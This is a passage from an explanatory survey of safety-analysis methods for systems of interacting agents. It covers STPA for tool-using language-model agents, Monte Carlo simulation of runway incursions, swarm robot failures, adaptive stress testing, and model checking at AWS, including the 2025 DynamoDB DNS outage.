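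STPA gives no probabilities, so a company with a hundred scenarios can't tell from the analysis which are most likely or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Kaloudi and Li compared four methods on a hypothetical swarm of drones that receive false sensor data. Unlike a similar variant of FMEA, a variant of STPA that also covers security could represent interactions and feedback loops, but the STPA variant couldn't handle uncertainty. Combining STPA with fault trees can help where the probabilities are known.

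The numbers in other methods can also be misleading. Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA calculated risk scores by multiplying three ratings from 1 to 5, for severity, probability and detectability. An attacker posing as a measuring device scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 out of a possible 125, despite the highest severity, because the analysts estimated its probability at 0.01%. As with the fraudulent letter in the payment example, such an estimate is little more than a guess.

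In an STPA analysis, people still review a model on paper. If the diagram omits a third agent that can change the pool of servers, the table will omit that agent's commands too. Ale and Slater object more generally that models of whole systems become intractable. The hazard on the emergency line depends on whether loading takes longer than five minutes, which someone has to measure because even a correct diagram of the agents and servers doesn't show it.

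### STPA for agents that use tools

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, try to turn the results of the analysis into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a language-model calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. All three tools work correctly, and the harm comes from using them together.

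Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They list the people the agent affects, what each of them values, the corresponding losses and the behaviour that could cause those losses. They derive two requirements from this analysis: notification emails must not contain private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees when an event changes. They then translate these requirements into precise rules about which data can reach which tool and the order in which the agent can use the tools. A program outside the agent would check every tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it. The program would also ensure that required emails are sent.

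To test the idea, they wrote a formal model and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. These results are preliminary and apply only to the model, as the researchers had yet to build the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The protection also depends on correct labels, so the rules would let the appointment's title through if it were wrongly labeled "public".

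The example has only one agent. If two colleagues each had such an agent, each agent could move a shared meeting to suit its owner, notify everyone and keep private details out of the emails. The agents could then move the meeting back and forth indefinitely without breaking either rule. A full STPA would have a good chance of finding this problem because it includes drawing the control structure, a step the shortened version omits, and the drawing would show two agents with authority over the same event.

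### Having language models do the analysis

STPA takes a lot of work, especially for beginners, and its repetitive tables are an obvious task for software. Thomas worked on automating it before today's language models existed, in his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. More recent tools use language models to draft the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints.

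Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that such a tool can itself affect safety. It may cite a standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which model produced which result. They built an STPA tool and applied STPA to tools of this kind. From the hazards they found, they derived eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every use of a model. They added these, along with 21 principles for the content of the analysis, to the model's instructions.

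They then had the tool analyse its own design and checked how many of the principles appeared in the results. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, together covered 18 of the 21 principles on content and all eight on running the tool. A weaker pair covered 12 of the content principles and three of those on running the tool. The result therefore depends on the models used, much as a human analysis depends on the analyst.

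These scores are weak evidence of whether a model would find an unknown hazard. The researchers already had the list of principles, and the program that checked for them searched for certain words without assessing the reasoning. In another of their tests, the model listed the most hazards of AI tools when its instructions contained no principles at all, which suggests it wasn't merely repeating its instructions. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier, promising result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

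On 20 tasks designed to provoke unsafe answers, the 21 content principles raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The researchers were testing their own tool and principles, so a trial by others on real projects would be stronger evidence.

The tool also prevents a common omission, which is to skip one of the four types of unsafe control action. For every command, a conventional program creates an entry for each type, and the language model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also lists the controllers and commands. If it left out the saving agent, every entry for the emergency line could be complete without any mention of servers switching off too soon. An engineer with time to check only one part of the output should therefore check that list.

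## Simulating many interacting agents

An STPA table can record that switching off a loading server is dangerous, but it can't show how often the two agents on the emergency line would do so. That depends on how long servers take to load, when people call and how each agent reacts to the other. In agent-based simulation, engineers run a model of all the agents and their surroundings to see what the interactions produce. They could simulate 10,000 busy evenings on the emergency line, varying the call and loading times, and count the evenings on which callers got no answer. The simulation could reveal the conflict between the agents even if nobody had thought of it beforehand, as long as the model included the loading times and both agents' rules.

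### From a model of each agent to the cause of an accident

The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR uses this method for air traffic, where pilots, controllers and automatic systems react to each other. In *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, Blom, Stroeve and de Jong illustrate it with the example of a runway that taxiing aircraft sometimes cross while others are taking off.

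The analysts first model each agent, including how its behaviour varies. An aircraft can be medium or heavy, and its brakes may be weaker than usual. A pilot looks out at irregular intervals, takes time to react and acts on beliefs that may be wrong. *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation* (Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues, 2013) uses a later version of the model and includes beliefs about where the aircraft are, what mode a system is in and what the other agents intend to do. A pilot who is lost may think the runway ahead is an ordinary taxiway. If the controller assumes that the pilot is not lost, neither has a reason to correct the other.

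Next, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the encounter many times with the uncertain quantities drawn at random each time. In one run the pilot may look up just before the other aircraft starts to roll, and in another just after. The program checks each run for an unsafe state, here two aircraft touching, and counts the runs in which it occurs.

Bouarfa and colleagues then traced the collisions back to their causes. They recorded when each important event first happened in a run, such as an alert, a radio warning or a pilot braking, and where both aircraft were at that moment. When they compared the runs that ended in a collision with those that didn't, they found that the outcome depended largely on whether the people involved detected the conflict early. Events in the runs also departed from the official plan, in which the controller notices a conflict first and warns the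 pilots. The pilot of the taxiing aircraft might notice the conflict before the controller did and still be too late to avoid a collision.

### Why rare events need special sampling

In the model that Blom, Stroeve and de Jong describe, the total collision risk for an aircraft crossing by mistake in front of a departing one was 7.1 in a billion. At that probability, a million random runs would almost certainly contain no collision at all. If each run has a probability p of ending in a collision, N runs produce about Np collisions, and the standard error of the estimated probability, as a fraction of that probability, is about

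1 / √(Np).

Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 collisions, which would take 14 billion runs. Blom, Stroeve and de Jong estimate that such calculations would have to be sped up by a factor of 100,000 to a million to be practical.

One solution is to simulate dangerous conditions separately and weight each result by how often the condition occurs:

P(collision) = Σᵢ P(condition i) × P(collision | condition i).

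The conditions in the runway model include the pilot's beliefs, the weight of each aircraft, and whether the alerts, stop lights and radios work. The most important is the taxiing pilot's mistaken belief that he is on an ordinary taxiway, which accounts for 6.0 of the 7.1 in a billion probability of a collision. Given this mistake, the probability of a collision is 0.00017. A million runs that all start with the mistake would produce about 170 collisions, enough for a standard error of about 8%. Multiplying the collision rate in these runs by the probability of the mistake, about 1 in 28,000 on these figures, gives the 6.0 in a billion.

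A fault tree also breaks a risk into conditions, but Blom, Stroeve and de Jong warn that it can only crudely approximate the feedback loops in air traffic. In the simulation, the agents can still influence each other within every condition.

Analysts can also divide the path to an accident into stages. They might start with 10,000 runs and keep those in which the aircraft come within a kilometre of each other. They would then copy these runs, continue each copy with different random events, and keep those in which the distance falls below 500 metres. Later stages would repeat this with smaller distances. If there are five stages and one run in 40 gets through each, the probability of an accident is about 1 in 100 million. Analysts can estimate this with about 50,000 partial runs because each stage after the first starts from situations that are already dangerous.

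### One runway, two analyses

Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, assessed the risk of one operation twice. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway. As Blom and colleagues describe the operation, visibility is good and aircraft frequently cross a runway that others use for departures. An automatic system alerts the air traffic controller if one aircraft is crossing while another is taking off, and the controller can then warn both pilots by radio.

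For the first assessment, Stroeve and colleagues used an event tree, which starts with something going wrong, here the mistaken crossing, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of events. For the second, which they call multi-agent dynamic risk modelling, they simulated the people and machines as agents that act at varying times and respond to each other. They then used rare-event sampling to estimate the risk.

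The two assessments differed considerably in how much the performance of each person and system affected the accident risk. The clearest difference was over the alerting system. According to Blom and colleagues, early assessments with fault trees and event trees suggested that it would reduce the risk significantly, while the simulation showed that the alerts and the controller together did little to reduce it.

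Bouarfa and colleagues did new runs of the agent-based model with all 16 combinations of safeguards on and off, a million times each. In every run, the taxiing pilot mistakenly enters the runway crossing, which is 1,000 metres from the start of the runway. The table shows eight of the combinations, with some values calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

| Safeguards missing | Probability of a collision | Compared with normal |
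|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017% | 1 |
| Alerts | 0.019% | 1.1 times |
| Controller's own observation | 0.019% | 1.1 times |
| Observation by the pilot taking off | 0.032% | 1.9 times |
| Alerts and observation by the pilot taking off | 0.21% | 12.5 times |
| Everything except observation by the taxiing pilot | 1.8% | about 106 times |
| Observation by the taxiing pilot | 1.0% | 60 times |
| All of them | 9.5% | 556 times |

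Even with every safeguard missing, more than 90% of the mistaken crossings end without a collision, because the taxiing aircraft happens to pass in front of or behind the other one. The best safeguard is the taxiing pilot looking out of the window, although this pilot's mistake caused the danger.

The alerts add so little because of their timing. Blom and colleagues explain that, in most situations where an alert lets the controller warn a pilot, one of the pilots has already noticed the conflict and begun to resolve it. If neither has noticed, there is often too little time for the system to raise an alert, the controller to understand it and speak, and a pilot to brake.

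An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead someone using an event tree. Suppose that, in 1,000 mistaken crossings that would otherwise end in a collision, the pilots avoid 990 collisions by themselves. The alerts lead to a warning in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so an analyst might assume they work 90% of the time and expect them to prevent nine of the remaining ten collisions. But if 891 of the warnings go to pilots who are already braking, only nine go to pilots who need them. If eight of those nine arrive too late, the alerts prevent one of the ten collisions.

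An analyst could represent this in an event tree by giving the alerts a 10% chance of success when both pilots have failed. But the 10% is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly everyone acts in the same few seconds. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that the risk can't be determined from the performance of individual people and systems and the relations between them, because it emerges from all their interactions together. Experts who had earlier assessed a similar operation without simulation made much the same mistake. Blom, Stroeve and de Jong report that these experts overestimated how much the pilots and the controller together did to prevent collisions.

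The alerts reduce the risk in some cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that the airport doesn't need them, even though Bouarfa and colleagues write in their abstract that alerting systems "do not really reduce the safety risk". In their results, the alerts reduce the risk by a factor of 6.5 when the pilot taking off isn't watching and the taxiing pilot is, and by a factor of 46 when the controller isn't watching either. The pilot taking off often still has time to brake after a warning, but by then the taxiing pilot has usually started to cross.

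The value of the alerts therefore depends on how often the pilot taking off fails to watch. Suppose this happens in 5% of cases. Relative to the normal risk, the average risk with alerts would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.9, or about 1.05. Without alerts it would be 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 12.5, or about 1.67, so the alerts would remove more than a third of the risk. They might matter more in fog, but these runs cover only good visibility.

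The size of the smallest effects is also uncertain. A million runs produce about 170 collisions with alerts and about 187 without, and a difference of 17 could easily be due to chance. That is enough runs to rule out a large benefit from alerts when everyone is watching, but not to distinguish a small benefit from none.

### What the runway results could be checked against

Comparing two models can't show which is closer to reality, and runway collisions are too rare to show it either. The probabilities in event trees come largely from databases and interviews with experts, who have seldom seen how people behave in the last seconds before a collision. People who build simulations also lack data. Blom, Stroeve and de Jong write that good statistics gathered under the right conditions almost never exist, so analysts combine limited data with expert judgement to estimate each number in the model.

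They think a model can be validated without being perfect. They recommend listing the ways it differs from the real operation, estimating how much each difference could raise or lower the calculated risk, and adjusting the result. The differences can come from numerical approximations, parameter values, the model's structure, hazards it leaves out, or the modellers' misunderstanding of the operation. This gives a best estimate of the risk in the real operation, with a 95% confidence interval. They left this step out of their runway example, so the figure of 7.1 in a billion applies only to the model. Bouarfa and colleagues' percentages are also results for the model.

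The evidence about how incursions begin is better. NLR's *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (2016) sets out 169 main scenarios, which can describe almost 99% of a set of more than 200 real incursions in the United States. This supports the choice of scenarios to simulate, but not the collision probabilities the simulations produce.

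Near misses could provide a stronger test. American airports reported about a thousand incursions a year from 2008 to 2013, and the authorities put about 1.2% in the two most severe categories. In most of those, the aircraft came within 40 metres of each other. Analysts could check whether their model produces a similar spread of closest distances from the same starting situations. They could also compare the times of real alerts with the times pilots began to brake, which would directly test the explanation for the disagreement. Ideally, independent researchers would do this, because NLR developed the simulation method and its staff also took part in the comparison.

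Until someone does, the simulation provides better evidence about the alerts, because it includes the delays in dispute. Its finding that a warning can come too late to help is more trustworthy than the exact factors.

### Robots that partly fail

The two aircraft have different roles, and losing one agent's attention can be disastrous. Engineers often expect a swarm, a large group of simple robots with no leader, to cope better because the others can carry on if one breaks down. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini (2005) argued in *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* that anyone who wants to use swarms for important work should analyse them as carefully as other critical systems.

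Winfield and Nembrini (2006) published an FMEA of such a swarm in *Safety in Numbers*. Its robots had to stay together by wireless communication, move towards a beacon and surround it. Winfield and Nembrini considered what would happen to the swarm if a robot lost its motors, communications, sensors, control system or everything at once. The swarm could tolerate most of these failures. For example, the other robots would avoid a completely dead robot as they would any other obstacle.

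A robot that has lost only its motors is more dangerous. It can't move, but it still communicates, so its neighbours continue to treat it as a member of the group and try to stay near it. The FMEA predicted that it could anchor the swarm and prevent it from reaching the beacon. The analysts found this harmful interaction on paper because they asked what each failure would do to the whole swarm, not only to the robot. But an FMEA doesn't show how long the swarm would be delayed or whether a larger swarm would cope better.

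Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) investigated this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using real robots and a reliability model. The robots again had to reach a beacon together, but no robot could steer towards it alone because each could only detect whether the beacon was shining on it. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference made the group drift towards the beacon.

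The researchers deliberately caused failures during the trials. Robots that failed completely did relatively little harm, but robots with failed motors and working electronics held the others back, as the FMEA had predicted. The healthy robots could eventually break free, but in a larger swarm this takes longer, and more robots are likely to fail in the meantime. This is the worst kind of partial failure, and Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that it makes reliability fall quickly as the swarm grows.

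Whether adding robots makes a swarm more reliable depends on how the number of failures it can tolerate grows with its size. Suppose each robot has a 5% chance of losing its motors during a job. A swarm of ten that can tolerate one such failure succeeds 91% of the time. A swarm of a hundred succeeds 99% of the time if it can tolerate ten failures, but only 4% of the time if it can still tolerate only one. These numbers are invented, and the real swarm fell between the two cases because it could recover. But an engineer who assumes that tolerance grows in proportion to size, when it is closer to fixed, will add robots and make the swarm less reliable.

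The robots would be less vulnerable to an anchored member if their rules put less weight on staying together, but they might then fail to reach the beacon. Bjerknes and Winfield thought that large swarms would need a new approach to fault tolerance. One possibility is for robots to detect a neighbour that isn't moving and stop treating it as a member. In AERoS, a later process for assuring robot swarms, engineers specify and verify the behaviour of the whole swarm.

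### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Most runs in a random simulation are uneventful, even if engineers sample dangerous conditions more often. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely sequence of chance events that ends in failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed as a successor to the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory, such as to climb or descend. The outcome depends on both aircraft, because each pilot may respond promptly, respond late or manoeuvre unexpectedly, and this affects what the system on the other aircraft should do next.

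The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At each step of a simulated flight, the search program influences the chance events, such as how a pilot manoeuvres. If the events are x₁, x₂, … and each has a probability given what has happened so far, the program tries to find a path to failure with the largest possible value of

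log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + …

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, a failure that requires three events, each with a probability of one in ten, has a total probability of one in 1,000. The program would rank it above a failure that requires a single event with a probability of one in 10,000.

The program learns by trial and error. It gets a higher score for more likely events and a penalty if the flight ends without a failure. The penalty grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so the program spends more time exploring variations of close misses than of wide ones. The method, called Monte Carlo tree search, also makes the program try some less promising branches in case they lead to a higher score.

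The program doesn't need access to the inner workings of ACAS X. It only needs to control the random numbers in the simulation and to find out how likely the events were and how close the aircraft came. This makes the method suitable for complicated software and for agents from different suppliers. Lee and colleagues found that it was much better than ordinary random search at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. It also worked for encounters with more than one other aircraft.

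Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) later described an extension in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that searches for failures that occur with one system but not with another. Any collision-avoidance system will fail in some encounters, for instance if a pilot turns towards the other aircraft at the last moment. An encounter in which a new system fails and an older one succeeds is more useful to the new system's designers, because it shows that the failure can be avoided with an existing design.

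A path found in this way doesn't show how likely failure is overall. The most likely path may have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 other paths, each with a probability of one in 10 million, add up to one in a thousand. An engineer who fixed only the first path would leave nearly all the risk. Random or rare-event sampling is better for estimating the total probability, while adaptive stress testing is better for finding failures to fix. If the search finds nothing, there may be no failure, or the program may have stopped too soon.

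### Can a simulation show more than its makers put in?

All these methods depend on a model, and the people who build it can overlook the car ferry as easily as a review board can. A search program can select only from events that people included in the model, and it calculates how likely those events are from probabilities that people supplied.

The objection is right that people choose a simulation's inputs, but they may not foresee the results. The runway model's inputs were reaction times, braking distances and rules for raising alerts. Running it showed that many warnings would come too late, a conclusion that experts hadn't reached when they assessed such an operation without simulation. Similarly, someone could write both booksellers' pricing rules into a program without expecting them to raise a textbook's price to $23 million.

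In *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013) studied how much a model can include. Their starting point was a set of more than 4,000 hazards that NLR has collected since 1995 in brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. They condensed these to 525 general hazards, such as a tired pilot or two air traffic centres with different versions of a flight plan. They then took about half of the 525 and asked which building blocks a model would need to represent them.

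The 13 building blocks that NLR already used could represent 58% of these hazards well. With 11 more from a university research group and 14 new ones, the share rose to 92%, and another 6% could be represented in part. The block that covered the most hazards represents how agents' beliefs about each other can differ, which fits the runway scenario. A team of analysts made these judgments by reasoning about each hazard, without running the models. The figures show what a model could include, but a particular model may include much less. The list also contains only hazards that people had thought of or experienced.

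Analysts can separately estimate how much an omitted hazard would change the result. But Blom, Stroeve and Bosse warn that this estimate may miss emergent behaviour, because the hazard never interacts with the agents in the model.

*Supporting Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis Using Multi-Agent Simulation* (Alexander and Kelly, 2013) describes SimHAZAN, a method that uses simulation to look for such interactions in groups of independent systems that work together, such as the vehicles and aircraft of a military unit. Analysts build the model from existing descriptions of the system in a standard format. They then make agents deviate from their intended behaviour, for example by losing communications or reacting late, and run the simulation with different combinations of deviations.

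Analysts can rarely try every combination of deviations, so they ignore those whose estimated probability falls below a set limit. Suppose there are 20 possible deviations, each with an independent probability of 1%. They form more than a million combinations. If the analysts ignore any combination less likely than about one in a million, they need to consider only the 1,351 combinations with up to three deviations, including the case with none. A computer can easily simulate that many if each run is short, but people could not work through them by hand.

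The runs produce long logs, and finding an accident in a log doesn't explain why it happened. Alexander and Kelly use machine learning to find which combinations of deviations tend to lead to accidents, then trace the agents' behaviour through individual runs to find out why. On the emergency line, the learning program might point to slow loading, and the trace would show the conflict between the two agents.

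The best answer to the objection is that engineers can check the explanation of a simulated accident without trusting the rest of the model. They can find out whether real servers take six minutes to load and whether the saving agent really has a five-minute rule. If the accident depends on a mistake in the model, they have wasted some time. When a simulation produces no accidents, engineers who rely on that result have to trust the whole model and assume that its makers left out nothing important. Even with a perfect model, they would also need enough runs for the absence of accidents to be good evidence of safety.

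Alexander and Kelly concluded from a case study that their method could reveal hazards that are hard to find with traditional techniques. They ran the study themselves, so it is stronger as support for the idea than as a measure of the benefit.

Simulation works best when analysts can describe an agent by its rules, its reaction times and a list of likely deviations. Such a description is much harder to write for a language model, as is a complete contract, so a useful simulation may have to include the actual model.

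## Checking every reachable state of a design model

A simulation that produces no accidents may have missed an unlucky sequence of events. Model checking removes this doubt if the model is small enough. Engineers write a precise description of a design, and a program explores every state the design can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds none, no sequence of events in the model, however unlikely, breaks the rule.

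### Two agents and one record

Suppose two software agents publish a bus company's timetable. The public record shows version 1, agent A has version 2, and agent B has version 3. Each agent first checks whether its version is newer than the one in the record. If it is, the agent then overwrites the record. Otherwise, it stops.

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. Here it consists of each agent's progress and the version the record shows. The allowed steps are the checks and the overwrites, and either agent may take the next step. The engineers also need an invariant, a property that must hold in every reachable state. A sensible invariant is that the record shows version 3 once B has finished.

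The program begins with the starting state, finds every state one step away, then every new state two steps away, and so on. This model has ten reachable states, and the tenth breaks the rule.

| Step | What happens | Version in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 |
| 1 | A checks that 2 is newer than 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B checks that 3 is newer than 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B overwrites the record | 3 |
| 4 | A overwrites the record | 2 |

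Agent A's check was correct when A made it, but out of date by the time A acted on it. The program works outwards from the starting state, so the first failure it finds takes the fewest possible steps to reach, which makes it easier for engineers to see what went wrong.

A simulation could easily miss this failure. If A's check and overwrite are a millisecond apart and B overwrites the record at a random moment within the same hour, the failure occurs about once in 3.6 million runs. The model checker finds it because it explores every reachable state, however unlikely.

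The engineers could repair the design by combining the check and the overwrite into one step that nothing can interrupt. The repaired model has only four states, and none of them breaks the rule.

Searching states takes far less work than going through every order of events, because many orders lead to the same state. Four agents that take five steps each can interleave in 11.7 billion orders. But at any point each agent has completed between zero and five steps, so there are only 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of progress. There are more states if the agents also change shared data, because the program must distinguish the different values.

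An invariant is a safety property, which rules out something bad. The timetable rule would hold even if B never published anything, because it applies only once B has finished. Engineers therefore add liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as version 3 appearing in the record.

### Model checking at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has used model checking since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes the early years. Engineers wrote their models in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing designs, and searched them with a program called TLC. By 2015 they had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and the article gives results for six components.

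| Service | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of stored data | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Copying data and tracking which machines belong to a group | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | None found, one missed |
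| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing the group of machines | One bug |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could have lost data, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. With only two possible steps at each point, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length. The bug had passed extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests. Tim Rath, who had designed this part of DynamoDB, had simulated lost, duplicated and reordered messages and run long stress tests on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, and found several earlier bugs that way. He is convinced that more work of this kind would not have found this bug.

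Another team tried the method on a known bug that several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC found another sequence in which the problem still occurred. The engineer may have known which details to include, so this was easier than finding an unknown bug. But in another case, two engineers independently modelled the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same bug.

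All six authors worked at AWS when they wrote the article, and some of them were checking their own designs. They don't compare model checking with an equal amount of extra review or testing, so their claim that no other technique they know would have found these bugs rests on their judgement. They do report that TLC missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check liveness.

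Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, described a broader set of methods. Many engineers had found TLA+ hard to learn, so AWS turned to P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. Teams on S3, DynamoDB and other major services now use it. When engineers redesigned S3 so that reads would always return the latest version of a file, P helped them eliminate several bugs before they wrote the final code.

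Other methods work on the real software. In deterministic simulation, a test program controls the order of events, so engineers can repeat a rare sequence exactly. Since 2023, the PObserve tool has checked logs from running systems against the behavior the P model allows. AWS also deliberately causes faults, and Amazon's online store ran 733 such experiments before Prime Day 2024.

This account is also by insiders, and Brooker co-wrote the 2015 one too. Brooker and Desai give examples of success but don't count the bugs that were missed or the important components that nobody modelled.

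### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

One such component failed on the night of 19 October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its computers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how the DNS entry for DynamoDB in that region became empty.

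A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans that set out which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out these plans. They work independently so that the others can continue if one fails. The outage involved two of the copies.

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it.
2. It fell far behind, while the Planner produced many newer plans.
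3. The second Enactor applied one of these newer plans and started a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared with it.

The first four steps repeat the timetable failure on a larger scale. The missing plan also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB's problems lasted almost three hours, and the effects on other AWS services continued into the afternoon.

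Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later gave more detail in a talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used a lock to take turns, and one of them failed to get it several times in a row. The designers had expected that an Enactor might occasionally install a slightly outdated plan, which was harmless because a newer one would soon replace it, but they hadn't expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately.

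Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the extra Enactors, the lock and the clean-up were all meant to make the system more reliable.

### Would a model have prevented the outage?

According to Howard, his team had formal models of many parts of DynamoDB but not of the system that managed its addresses. They built one in TLA+ after the outage, and it showed the original design was correct, but over the years the code had come to differ from the design in small details. Howard concluded that a model made at the beginning "wouldn't necessarily have helped us".

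An up-to-date model might have helped. Newcombe and colleagues had recommended checking every significant change against the model, and reported that this had prevented several serious bugs. But an engineer has to recognise that a change affects the design, which is less likely when each change is small. Comparing the system's logs with a model, as PObserve does, might have revealed a difference between them that nobody had noticed in the code. AWS hasn't published enough detail to show whether either approach would have worked. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB Don't Leave Me Hanging* criticises the hour-long talk for spending only twelve seconds on the bug.

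Outsiders have shown that a model checker can find the failure if the model describes the system as it was that night. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled a simplified version of the system with one Planner and two Enactors. The checker stored 23,201 states and found a sequence in which the clean-up deletes the plan in use. Younas had read AWS's summary first, and he acknowledges that he had hindsight and guessed at some internal details.

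Even when a failure is already known, a model with too little detail can miss it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a ChatGPT translation of Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as a single uninterruptible step, so the failure could not occur. It appeared only when the step was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Combining steps repairs the timetable design if the real agents also work that way; otherwise, it only hides the bug in the model.

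The outage shows that a company with over a decade of successful experience can leave a critical component out of its model checking, which provides assurance only for the parts that somebody chose to model. Model checking did not approve a faulty system in this case, because there was no model to check.

### What a clean result leaves open

A model can quickly grow to have too many states to search. *Token Coherence* (2026) checked a method for keeping shared documents consistent between language-model agents. With three agents and one document, the model had about 2,400 states. If each agent multiplied that number by the same factor, a model with ten agents would have nearly 200 billion. The paper states a belief that the method also works for ten agents but doesn't claim to have verified it.

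Engineers usually deal with this by checking a small version of the model, such as one with three agents and at most two waiting messages. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, since many need only a few agents to occur. But a clean result doesn't rule out a failure that needs a fourth agent, unless someone can prove that larger systems behave like the small one.

**The gap between the model and the code.** Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers usually ask how they can know the code matches the verified design, and that "the answer is we do not know". After the outage, Howard's team had an AI assistant compare the new model with the code that had been running. It found the differences that led to the failure, along with others that were only simplifications in the model, and engineers had to tell them apart. Such comparisons could reduce the work of keeping models up to date, but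 they are weaker evidence than a proof because an assistant may overlook a difference.

A model checker also can't report a violation of a property nobody wrote down. In the emergency line example, one agent keeps starting servers and the other keeps switching them off before they are ready. A check that the pool never exceeds 20 servers would pass. Someone would have to add the property that the pool must eventually grow if callers keep waiting for the checker to expose the problem.

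Some harmful behaviour is hard to state as a property. Newcombe and colleagues describe slowdowns that get worse as customers' programs repeat their requests, much as resent messages overloaded the alarm network. The system still makes progress, so it may not violate any safety or liveness property, but it is useless to customers. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such slowdowns with a formal model.

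Something similar happened later on the night of the outage. Once DynamoDB was working again, a program that manages the physical machines behind AWS's virtual servers had to renew its control over a huge number of them. Its attempts expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers ended this by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulation for such problems, sometimes by adding probabilities to existing TLA+ or P models.

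### Agents without a finite specification

An Enactor can do only what its code allows, whereas a language-model agent can write any message and may use its tools in ways nobody listed. No finite model covers everything such an agent could do, but engineers can still model the points where agents affect each other.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of three to seven agents. If an agent may either approve a document or ask for changes, the model contains both branches, and TLC checks both against every possible order of the other agents' steps. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the language model decides or how likely each choice is. Within set limits on waiting messages, TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock at once, that the agents never all wait for each other, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. It doesn't check the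 quality of the agents' work.

A language model wrote a protocol for each of 48 tasks. Whenever TLC found a failing sequence, the model used it to repair the protocol. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the others needed at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, but no check took longer than a minute.

The researchers then ran the agents on their own set of tasks. With unchecked protocols, 31.1% of runs got stuck, either because agents waited for each other or because they kept working without progress. With checked protocols, this fell to 14.1%, a large improvement, but runs still got stuck even though TLC had found no way for those protocols to deadlock. The agents received the protocol as written instructions and sometimes carried out the steps in the wrong order. A separate program blocked messages that the protocol never allows, but it didn't enforce the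 order.

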